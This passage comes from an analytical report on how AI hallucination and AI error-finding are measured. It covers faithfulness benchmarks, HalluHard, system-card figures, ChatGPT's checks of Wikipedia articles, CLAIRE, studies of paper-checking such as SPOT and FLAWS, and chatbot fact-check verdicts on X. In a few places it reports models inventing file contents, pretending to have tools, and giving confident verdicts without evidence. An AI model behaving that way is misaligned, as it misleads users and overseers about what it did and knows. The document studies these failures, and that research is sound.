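Yona and colleagues also acknowledge a rival explanation, that models contain the information needed to separate truth from error but researchers have not yet found how to extract it. They doubt this, because methods for detecting signs of truthfulness inside a model tend to fail on new kinds of question. They propose that models answer and say how sure they are. If a model were 60% confident in a group of answers, users would then still get the correct ones, which they would lose if the model declined to answer. Yona and colleagues would count only confident errors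 as hallucinations. But a hedged false claim is still false, and someone copying the answer into an article can easily drop the hedge.

### Staying faithful to a supplied document

Other tests check a model's answer against a supplied document, even where the document is wrong. Suppose a report says a bridge opened in 1931, but it opened in 1932. These tests would count a summary that repeats 1931 as faithful, and one that changes the date to 1932 as containing an unsupported claim, even though 1932 is correct.

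Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs a well-known leaderboard that measures how often models invent details when summarising documents. The company's own Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model checks whether each document supports the summary. Each summary is scored as a whole, so one unsupported detail counts against a model as much as a summary that is invented throughout. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the leaderboard alongside AA-Omniscience in its chapter on responsible AI.

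FACTS Grounding, from the same family of tests as the closed-book questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, uses longer documents and more varied requests. Language models judge the answers and reject any that don't address the request, so a model can't score well by saying very little.

Fan and colleagues object to using this kind of test to measure hallucination because they think it depends heavily on whether a model can follow an instruction to use only the document. A model that adds a true fact from memory has disobeyed the instruction but not made anything up. The objection matters less for tasks where adding outside information is a fault, such as summarising a patient's record.

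Legal work is another such task. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of a test by Harvey, a legal software company, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. The current version also checks the work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains even one material hallucination, even when the work meets every criterion. That seems reasonable for a contract, which one invented clause could ruin, but the score can't be converted into an invention rate.

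Anthropic measures errors about supplied material separately from errors about the world. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, calls these input hallucinations and factual hallucinations. Input hallucinations include inventing the contents of a file and pretending to have a tool.

### Long answers with search and citations

HalluHard imitates the way people often ask for explanations rather than single facts, and then ask follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model generates two follow-up questions based on each conversation, so every conversation has three answers. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims.

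For law, research and medicine, a judge model extracts claims from the answers, runs up to five rounds of searches and reads the full text of sources, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if it can't find the cited source or if the source doesn't support what the model wrote. In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA but said its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist and marks the entire answer as hallucinated if it finds any. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim.

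The table gives the hallucination rates, in per cent, of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without search.

| | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
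| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search lowered both averages, but the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus 4.5 in programming. The averages combine different units, since programming is measured as a share of whole answers and the other three subjects as shares of claims. Both companies have since released several newer models, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best systems.

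Many of the claims these rates count as errors may be true, because a model without search has to recall both a fact and a document that supports it. Opus 4.5 without search failed to name a valid source for 38.6% of its claims about research, and for 83.9% the source did not support the content. With search, those figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5%, so Opus still often attributed details to papers that don't contain them. Fan and colleagues note that models can't open PDF files directly from the links they retrieve, which makes it harder to check such details.

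The hallucination rate also doesn't account for how much a model writes. In law, Opus 4.5 had almost the same rate at low and high reasoning effort, 46.2% and 44.8%, but at high effort it made more claims that the judge could check. Fan and colleagues took no more than five claims from each answer, yet the sample still grew from 1,184 to 1,454 claims. The number of hallucinated claims in the sample therefore rose from about 547 to 651, although the rate fell.

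In the subjects that require citations, later answers in a conversation had higher hallucination rates than earlier ones, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later. The models process the whole conversation each time they reply, so they may be building on their own mistakes. In programming conversations the rate fell, probably because the questions became narrower.

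The best-known study of news answers comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the test cases, regardless of language or region, according to a summary by the blog mr-branding (2025). Journalists marked the answers and counted poor sourcing as well as false statements, so the figure is not an invention rate. It also counts whole answers, so a much lower rate per claim could produce it, as with Noam Brown's Wikipedia pages. If each answer made ten independent claims, and each claim had a 5.8% chance of a problem, about 45% of answers would contain at least one.

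### Developers' figures from realistic use

Benchmark questions are usually harder or stranger than everyday questions. Developers can test models on their own users' conversations, which outside researchers rarely see. They report some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

In December 2025, OpenAI published error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, using a judge model with web access. About 0.8% of claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The second rate is about seven times the first, so comparisons with other companies' models depend on which one is used. GPT-5 Thinking had rates of 1.1% and 7.3%. GPT-5.1 Thinking, released between the two, did worse than both, at 1.5% and 8.8%.

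OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the company's newer flagship on a harder sample, conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. The test measures how often a new response contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that leave little time for reasoning. OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher on these conversations than in ordinary use.

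The choice of conversations also favours newer models. If two models are equally reliable but tend to fail on different questions, the newer one will look better in conversations chosen because users caught the older one making mistakes. The comparison between Astra and Sol has this bias to the extent that the complaints were about Sol or about models that fail on similar questions. The bias is most serious for the measure of repeated errors, because a model can avoid the reported error and make a different one.

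The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. The article doesn't identify the test or specify whether the rates are per claim or per response, so they can't be compared with the 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. It also reports that nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced any of the company's launch figures when the model came out.

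In the summary of its alignment tests for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reports that hallucination was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. This compares two of the company's own models, so it can't show whether Claude invents errors more or less often than ChatGPT.

A model can also start making more errors after an update. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. On a set of health questions, the new version's average answer was about 12% shorter. Shorter answers usually contain fewer claims, which would normally lower the share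 of answers with an error.

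## Measuring how well models find errors in existing texts

Searching a whole text for errors is harder than judging a single statement, because the model has to work out where to look. Researchers can measure a model's catch rate by using errors already documented in a text or by planting errors themselves. Some studies don't measure a catch rate and report only how many of the model's flags were right.

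### ChatGPT and 31 featured articles

Every day for a month from October 2025, Bayer gave ChatGPT 5 "Extended Thinking" a link to the featured article on Wikipedia's main page, along with Noam Brown's prompt, "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page". He checked every alleged error himself and, where he agreed, usually corrected the article in his own words. ChatGPT reported at least one error that he judged to be real in 28 of the 31 articles (90%). Other editors fully or partly reverted two of his 35 corrections.

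Bayer also published a verdict on each alleged error, which makes it possible to work out the precision of ChatGPT's flags.

| Bayer's verdict | Alleged errors |
|---|---|
| Valid, and he corrected it | 35 |
| Valid, but he left the article as it was | 3 |
| Inconclusive | 4 |
| Not applicable | 1 |
| Not an error | 13 |
| Total | 56 |

By this count, 38 of the 56 alleged errors were valid, a precision of 68%. Leaving out the five without a clear verdict raises precision to 75%. Three supposedly misspelled plant names count as one alleged error, following Bayer.

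ChatGPT's first suggestion for each article was valid in 24 of 31 cases (77%). Of its 25 further suggestions, which it often presented as optional, only 14 (56%) were valid. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a longer list would have contained a larger share of false alarms.

One valid report concerned a statement in an article on a snooker tournament that Neil Robertson had "required four snookers" in the penultimate frame of the final. According to match reports, he needed one. Bayer traced the error to a copy edit made a week before the article reached the main page. The editor had apparently misread "foul shots" as "four".

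In one mistaken report, ChatGPT said the article was wrong to place Tell es-Sakan, an archaeological site in Gaza, less than a mile inland. ChatGPT had measured two to three kilometres from the site to the mouth of a nearby river valley. Bayer checked a map and found that this was the wrong point on the coast and that the article was right.

Four of the 13 mistaken reports, and possibly a fifth, seem to have come from how ChatGPT read the page. In an article on the African striped weasel, for example, it reported that the translations of two Latin words were missing, although readers could see them. Better software for reading web pages might prevent such false alarms without any change in the model's knowledge.

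Some of the real errors had gone uncorrected for years. An article on the Gunpowder Plot had named the wrong sheriff for almost 16 years, and a Confederate politician's summary box had contained a wrong date for nearly 13. Bayer traced several errors to vandalism or careless edits by people. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports that models now add errors to Wikipedia too.

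Bayer was the only judge, and another editor, Wehwalt, disputed one of his verdicts. An article on the British fourpence said that the coin "could not co-exist" with the threepence, which had the same diameter. ChatGPT flagged this because both had circulated for about a decade, and Bayer accepted the objection as valid but a bit nitpicky. Wehwalt replied that it naturally takes time to discover that two coins are incompatible. He also complained that Bayer's new wording expressed a doubt that was not in the source. If Wehwalt is right, a false alarm produced a new error despite careful human review, the kind of harm that *h* represents in the formula for net error change.

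The prompt presupposes an error, and ChatGPT reported at least one in every article. All 31 articles may have contained errors, but the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT would have reported one in an article that had none. The prompt also allowed it to stop after finding one error, and it reported fewer than two per article on average. Since nobody independently searched the same articles for errors, the experiment can't show what share of them ChatGPT found.

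The 90% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 31 articles. If they were a random sample of featured articles, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to 97%. They weren't quite random because, as one commenter pointed out, the main page favours variety and more recently promoted articles. Another editor, Hog Farm, thought the method was promising for finding inconsistencies within an article but useless for claims that can be checked only in a book.

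### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, address the narrower task of finding statements in the English Wikipedia that contradict others in it. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but the page on the dukedom dated its creation to 1492, the year he was born.

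Their system, CLAIRE, uses a language model that alternates between searching Wikipedia and reasoning about what it finds. It can look up background information to tell apart people with the same name, or get an explanation of a technical term. It then scores the statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to conflict with something else in Wikipedia.

The researchers applied CLAIRE to 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them as contradictions, a precision of 52%. Those 23 are 3.3% of the sample. Semnani and colleagues describe this as a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions. Their 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, or from 37.6 million to 121.9 million facts across the encyclopedia.

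The 3.3% measures contradictions within Wikipedia, not the share of statements that are false. When two statements contradict each other, one of them may be true, and a false statement isn't counted if nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts it.

To compare automatic systems, the researchers needed a collection with many more contradictions. They started with 89,300 facts from important articles and discarded those for which a search found no apparent conflict. This left 1,880, which further checks reduced to the 955 facts of the WikiCollide dataset. Of these, 34.7% contradict something else in Wikipedia. Bayer points out in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* that this selection makes the dataset unrepresentative of Wikipedia as a whole.

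CLAIRE, running on GPT-4o, did best on the test half of WikiCollide, with an AUROC of 75.1%. This means it scores a randomly chosen contradictory fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one about three-quarters of the time. Two simpler systems had AUROCs of 73.0% and 72.2%.

AUROC summarises performance across all possible cut-off scores, so it doesn't give the catch rate at the cut-off somebody actually uses. CLAIRE's accuracy of 69.3% and its F1 score of 69.6%, which combines precision with the catch rate, imply that it caught about 86% of the contradictory facts and wrongly flagged about 42% of the consistent ones. The catch rate may be an overestimate, because the people who labelled the facts saw the evidence that CLAIRE had collected and could easily have missed the same contradictions it did.

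In the random sample, CLAIRE wrongly flagged only about 3% of the consistent facts. Its false alarm rate was higher on WikiCollide, probably mostly because the selection process for that dataset kept consistent facts that look as if they might contradict something. At the WikiCollide rate, only about 7.5% of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample would have been correct, instead of 52%.

Accuracy and AUROC can also lead to different conclusions about the same system. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o3-mini, CLAIRE's accuracy on the other half of WikiCollide barely changed, from 76.5% to 76.3%, but its AUROC fell from 80.9% to 68.1%. The scores from o3-mini clustered near 0 and 1, so an editor could make little use of them to decide which flags to check first.

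Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from missing context. It confused people who shared a name and treated rounded figures as contradictions. It also sometimes missed the difference between a fact and a belief, so it read "Alice believes Earth is flat" as contradicting "Bob believes Earth is round".

Semnani and colleagues then tested whether CLAIRE helped people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the editors had more to find than they would in ordinary articles. In a thread that Bayer quotes, the lead author concludes that language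 models are useful assistants for this work but not ready to do it alone.

### Errors in published papers

Studies of scientific papers have produced very different figures. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. SPOT draws on withdrawn preprints and on comments from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published research, and includes only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Models received the text and images of each paper and had to list every error with its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, catching 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%.

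The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* achieved a precision of 83.2%, nearly 14 times as high. It used a newer model, and a second run of GPT-5 removed flags that seemed mistaken. The two studies also counted correct flags differently. In *To Err Is Human*, people examined each flag and accepted any objective mistake, even a wrong cross-reference, whereas in SPOT a flag is correct only if it matches an error on the list.

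If a paper had one listed error and four unlisted real ones, a model that found all five and raised no false alarms would have a precision of 20% in SPOT. Son and colleagues treat their list as complete because their case studies suggested that models were very unlikely to have found other real errors. *To Err Is Human* gives some reason to doubt this, because its checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal, and at least one in 99.2% of them.

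The rates for o3 imply that it produced roughly 315 flags, of which about 19 matched the list. Its true precision depends on how many of the others were real errors. Even if half of the others were real errors, its precision would still be well below 83.2%.

The higher figure comes from 60 papers that may not be typical, because each contained at least one mistake that the checker considered potentially serious. The researchers who ran the study also judged the flags themselves. They considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially serious, and most of the rest would not change a paper's results. In one case, a paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The checker caught this without web access, so the right size must have come from its training.

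The average of 4.7 flags per paper includes some that were wrong and leaves out mistakes the checker missed. Multiplying it by the precision and dividing by the 60.0% catch rate on planted mistakes gives about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate assumes that both rates hold for the whole collection and that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on part of SPOT, the 29 errors in equations and proofs from its mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55.2% of them in a single attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, caught 89.7%. The tool divides a paper into overlapping sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and sends each section to a reviewing agent that can also see the whole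 paper. Another agent combines the reports and uses Google Search to look for invented references or theorems.

Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21.1%, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs, o3 had already caught 62.6% of the errors within four attempts. Son and colleagues also graded more strictly than Jayaram and colleagues, who accepted any description logically equivalent to the listed error.

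Some of the newer models' success could also come from having been trained on the answers. Son and colleagues used papers from 2024 onwards so that the models they tested were unlikely to have been trained on them. This safeguard is weaker for later models, which may have been trained on the retraction notices.

The newer study does not report the tool's precision, so the 89.7% could have come with few false alarms or many. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had used an earlier version before submitting papers to two conferences. Among the 733 respondents at ICML, a machine learning conference, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant gap in their theory, one that took more than an hour to fix. Only 64.8% described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Among the 124 respondents at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, the figures were 11.6% and 55.8%. The tool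 had reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and authors who found it useful may have been more likely to reply.

Running a model repeatedly raises the catch rate but can lower precision. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that, in each run, lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After ten runs, someone has to read about 100 reports to find one critical error. The final stage of their tool removes duplicates and unsupported reports.

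### Planted and natural errors

When researchers plant an error, they know where it is and what is wrong, so the catch rate is easy to calculate. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) argues that collections of natural errors are less dependable. Notes on withdrawn papers often don't identify the exact mistake, and PubPeer comments may rest on a misunderstanding. Unreviewed preprints may also contain other errors, so a model could find a real one and get no credit.

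Xi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 plant errors in recent conference papers. Each error was designed to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. The final test contains 713 papers, each with one planted error. A model may return up to ten passages, ranked by importance, and succeeds if one of them contains the error. GPT-5 did best, catching 39.1% of the errors with ten passages and 19.2% with three.

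The 39.1% catch rate depends heavily on which errors Xi and colleagues kept. GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors, and the filters removed most of them as too easy. For the last filter, the researchers told GPT-5 that the paper contained an error. It found about 53% of the remaining 1,358 errors, and they discarded those too. Gemini's errors went through the same process. The catch rate therefore covers only errors missed by the model that planted them, and it would have been much higher if the easy ones had been kept.

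Some planted errors aren't real errors. When people checked a sample, they accepted 53 of 59 from Gemini and 57 of 59 from GPT-5 as real. The others mostly restated assumptions or limitations already in the paper, so a model that rightly ignored one would be marked as having missed an error.

Planted errors can also be easier to spot because they clash with the rest of the text. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives an example in which a speed-up of 2.25 times is changed to 2.5 times in one place but not in the results section. A checker can find the mismatch without knowing anything about the subject. An author who sincerely believes something false will probably repeat it consistently. Xi and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the models change several passages to plant a single error.

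A benchmark of natural errors has a different bias. SPOT contains only errors that somebody noticed and an author later admitted, so it omits those that everybody has missed. A high catch rate on SPOT would show that a model can find errors that attentive readers find, but not how well it finds errors they miss.

The table compares the main results. None of these studies measured the same checker's catch rate on both planted and natural errors in similar papers, so they can't show how much the catch rate depends on whether the errors were planted.

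| Study and checker | Errors used for the catch rate | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, o3 | 91 natural | 21.1% | 6.1%, counting only listed errors |
| *To Err Is Human*, GPT-5 with a second pass | 90 planted | 60.0% | 83.2%, measured on natural errors |
| Xi and colleagues, GPT-5 with ten passages | 713 planted, easy ones removed | 39.1% | Not reported |
| Jayaram and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 natural, in equations and proofs | 55.2% | Not reported |
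| Jayaram and colleagues, Paper Assistant Tool | The same 29 | 89.7% | Not reported |

In *To Err Is Human*, the catch rate also varied with the kind of planted mistake, from 66.7% in mathematics to 53.8% in cross-references. Planting more mathematical mistakes would therefore have made the checker look better. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a way to control the mix. It maps the ideas in each paper and how they relate, uses the map to generate errors of chosen types, and grades each error by severity.

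The wording of the request matters too. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment in which Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found seven. Xi and colleagues recount that GPT-4 struggled with these papers when asked for a general review and did better when asked specifically for errors. Like Bayer, Son and colleagues asked specifically for errors, so their results may overstate how well a model finds errors when someone only asks what it thinks of a paper.

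### Estimating how many errors both checkers missed

Researchers can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by having two checkers search the same text separately. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) examines a version of this method that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. Biologists had already used the same idea to count animals. They marked and released the animals from one catch, then checked how many in a second catch were marked. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the idea to a study of fish published in 1896.

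Suppose a text has *e* errors, and two checkers have catch rates *p* and *q*. The first finds about *a* = *pe* errors and the second about *b* = *qe*. If they work independently, about *c* = *pqe* errors appear on both lists. The unknown catch rates then cancel out:

$$\frac{ab}{c}\approx\frac{pe\cdot qe}{pqe}=e$$

For example, suppose one checker finds 30 real errors and the other finds 25, with 15 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 25 / 15 = 50. Together they find 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different errors, so they miss about ten. The overlap also gives each checker's catch rate. The first finds 15 of the second's 25 errors, or 60%, and the second finds 15 of the first's 30, or 50%.

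Someone has to remove the false alarms from both lists before this calculation. A false alarm that appears on only one list makes the estimated total too high, because it adds to *a* or *b* but not to *c*.

The estimate is too low if both checkers tend to find the same easy errors. Suppose the text has 100 errors, 30 easy and 70 hard. The first checker finds 24 easy errors and 6 hard ones, and the second finds 18 easy and 7 hard. If they work independently within each group, they will share on average 14.4 easy errors and 0.6 hard ones. The lists again contain 30 and 25 errors with 15 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 50. That total implies that the checkers missed ten errors, when they actually missed 60.

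The results from SPOT suggest that running the same model twice would have this problem. In a single attempt, o3 found 18.4% of the errors. If it were equally likely to find each error on every attempt, four attempts would find about 56%. They found 37.8%, so o3 kept finding some errors and kept missing others. Yet SPOT also reports that separate runs rarely found the same errors, so a small overlap between two runs does not show that they are independent.

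The estimate can instead be too high if the two checkers are good at finding different kinds of errors. Within four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors but none of its duplicated images, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images and less than 5% of the equation and proof errors. SPOT contains 64 errors of these two kinds, but the formula would put the total above 270 if applied to both kinds together, because the two models found almost none of the same errors.

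Making a separate estimate for each kind of error reduces this bias, but only if both checkers can find errors of that kind. The formula gives no usable answer for the duplicated images because o3 found none of them. If every error one checker finds is also on the other's list, the formula gives an estimate of zero for the errors missed by both, even though both may have overlooked the same ones.

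## Measuring verdicts on single claims

Many people who check facts with a language model don't give it a whole text. They have one claim in mind and want to know whether it is true, false or impossible to decide. On the social network X, users ask for such verdicts several times a minute by tagging the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*

### From claim to verdict

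To reach a verdict, a model has to interpret the claim, find evidence, weigh it and choose a label. It can go wrong at any of these steps.

Small changes in wording can change what is being claimed. Lenz, a fact-checking platform, rewrites its users' claims before checking them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) gives the example of a user who complains that Canada is throwing Christians in jail for quoting the Bible. Lenz turns this into a dated claim that Canadian authorities have jailed people who quoted the Bible in public, and that they did so because those people were Christians. The new version is easier to check, but a few old cases would make it true without showing the widespread practice the user complained about.

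Factually's articles about the Chicago pastor, which aphyr criticised, went wrong when the search for evidence found only irrelevant pages. Factually should then have said that it could not decide.

A model can also rely on bad evidence. Full Fact asked several models whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. It linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

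The last step can fail even when the model has the facts right. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Its two lowest ratings both mean that a claim is inaccurate, and "Pants on Fire" also means that it is ridiculous. A model that confuses these two ratings has recognized that the claim is inaccurate but misjudged how ridiculous it is.

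### Predicting PolitiFact's ratings

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how well 15 models could predict these ratings. Stanford's article on chatbots and curated evidence summarises this study. The main comparison uses 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and October 2024. For each claim, the models chose one of the six ratings or answered "not enough information". The newest model version dates from March 2025, so the results describe systems several generations old.

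The study's main measure is macro F1. For each rating, precision *P* is the share of the model's uses of that rating that match PolitiFact's, and recall *R* is the share of PolitiFact's uses of it that the model matches. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. With web search and PolitiFact summaries, GPT-4o almost never used "Pants on Fire" wrongly, but it gave that rating to only 64% of the claims that deserved it, so its F1 for the rating was 0.78. A model that picked ratings at random would have a macro F1 of about 0.16 on these claims.

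The table shows macro F1 for some of the models. In the last two columns, each model also received six summaries of PolitiFact articles, chosen automatically for their similarity to the claim.

| Model | Claim only | Web search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
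| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Stanford reports that o3-mini's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 with curated summaries. GPT-4o with both search and summaries scored slightly higher. Without search or summaries, reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models. Web search made a large difference for OpenAI's models but not for Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its answers, so it may rarely have found anything useful.

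The summaries made the test much easier because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. In 98% of cases, the six summaries included one of the article about the claim being tested. A model could therefore do well by finding that summary and copying its rating, but Llama 3.2 3B still scored only 0.38.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can get from evidence to the right rating but are limited by their access to the right information. The second point is plausible, but the experiment can't establish the first, because the models always received the evidence together with the verdict. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would make the test fairer. It would also help to compare the models with a simple program that copies the rating from the most similar summary.

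Web search raises the same problem to a lesser degree. With search but no summaries, GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Its score of 0.76 is a reasonable guide to how well it would have served a user checking a claim that a fact-checker had already covered, but a much weaker guide to how it would handle new claims.

The six-point scale also made the models look worse at judging truth than they were. About 60% of the wrong answers from GPT-4o with search and summaries were on claims PolitiFact had rated "Pants on Fire", and the model probably rated most of these "False". DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes and colleagues, in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when the ratings were reduced to true and false. On the full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for "True" claims to 47% for "Mostly True" ones.

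The models were poor at recognising when they lacked the information to decide. DeVerna and colleagues treated "not enough information" as the right answer whenever the matching summary was missing. Models often gave a rating anyway, and when they did decline, the summary was often there. Missing summaries were rare, so almost never choosing "not enough information" would have lowered a model's scores only slightly.

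### When models disagree

Jordanov's study, published in May 2026, tested five models on 1,000 recent claims from Lenz's users, counting Gemini 3 Pro with and without search as two models. The others were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. On 67% of the claims, the five models did not all give the same verdict.

One different answer among the five models is enough to break unanimity, so that figure doesn't mean that any model was wrong 67% of the time. If each claim has exactly one correct label, and the most common label is always correct, then 25% of the individual verdicts were wrong. The real share could be higher, because the most common label can be wrong, or lower, because more than one label may be defensible.

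The labels were "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" and "False", and the prompt didn't define them. Jordanov assumes that only one can be correct for each claim, but a true statement can also be misleading. Opus put 45% of the claims in the two middle categories, while Gemini without search put only 6% there. That difference alone means the two models must disagree on at least 39% of the claims. They disagreed on 47%, so most of their disagreement could come from how they use the labels.

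Differences in labelling are a less convincing explanation for the 21% of claims that at least one model called "True" and another "False", where the forced choice probably mattered more. The prompt allowed only a single label, with no explanation or option to abstain. Three of the five systems had no search, and some claims concerned events from after their training. A model that couldn't know the answer still had to choose, and two models guessing could easily give opposite verdicts. Gemini's verdicts with and without search differed on 25% of the claims.

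*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, August 2026), a revised version of the study, fixed several of these problems. Every model could now search and gave its reasoning before its verdict, and the prompt defined the labels. The revised study also used newer models and different claims.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 997 |
| Systems with search | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
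| Labels | 4, undefined | 5, defined |
| At least one model disagreed, or no majority | 67% | 63% |
| Verdicts at least two labels apart | 34% | 23% |
| "True" against "False" | 21% | 3% |
| Minimum share of verdicts that were wrong, if one label is correct | 25% | 23% |

Jordanov and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions because the scale changed. With five labels, some models that would have chosen "False" in May could choose "Mostly False" instead. But even if "True" against "Mostly False" and "Mostly True" against "False" also count as opposites, the August figure is only 11%. This suggests that outright contradictions became less common with search, reasoning and newer models, although the two versions used different claims, which may explain some of the change. The 63% figure barely changed because it still includes every disagreement between neighbouring labels.

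The August study still gave models no option to abstain. Jordanov and colleagues argue that a user who asks for a verdict and gets none gains nothing, and that a refusal from one model can't be compared with a wrong verdict from another. But some claims can't be settled with the evidence available, and forcing a label on them gives the user false certainty.

The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the lowest rating in the group helped predict how much their verdicts would differ. Verdicts were at least two labels apart on only 3% of claims when every model rated its confidence at 9 or 10, but on 54% when at least one rated it at 6 or lower. An editor could use the lowest rating to decide which claims a person should check first. We can't tell from either version of the study how often the models were right, because nobody has yet established the correct verdicts, and five models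 can all make the same mistake.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

Grok and Perplexity reply publicly on X, so researchers can study the verdicts users actually received. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed about 1.67 million English-language requests made to the two bots between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

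On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity did 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Much of the bots' apparent error therefore reflects disagreement about the posts themselves. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the bot on X and were not significantly worse than the fact-checkers.

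*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures from the same project, based on 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Higher agreement was possible. If all three fact-checkers rated every post, a system that always gave the majority's verdict would have agreed with the average fact-checker between 73% and 80% of the time.

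Wack and Warren also collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the top-level posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. To check these verdicts, they had Perplexity rate a sample of the same posts. Excluding posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve, its ratings matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" verdicts.

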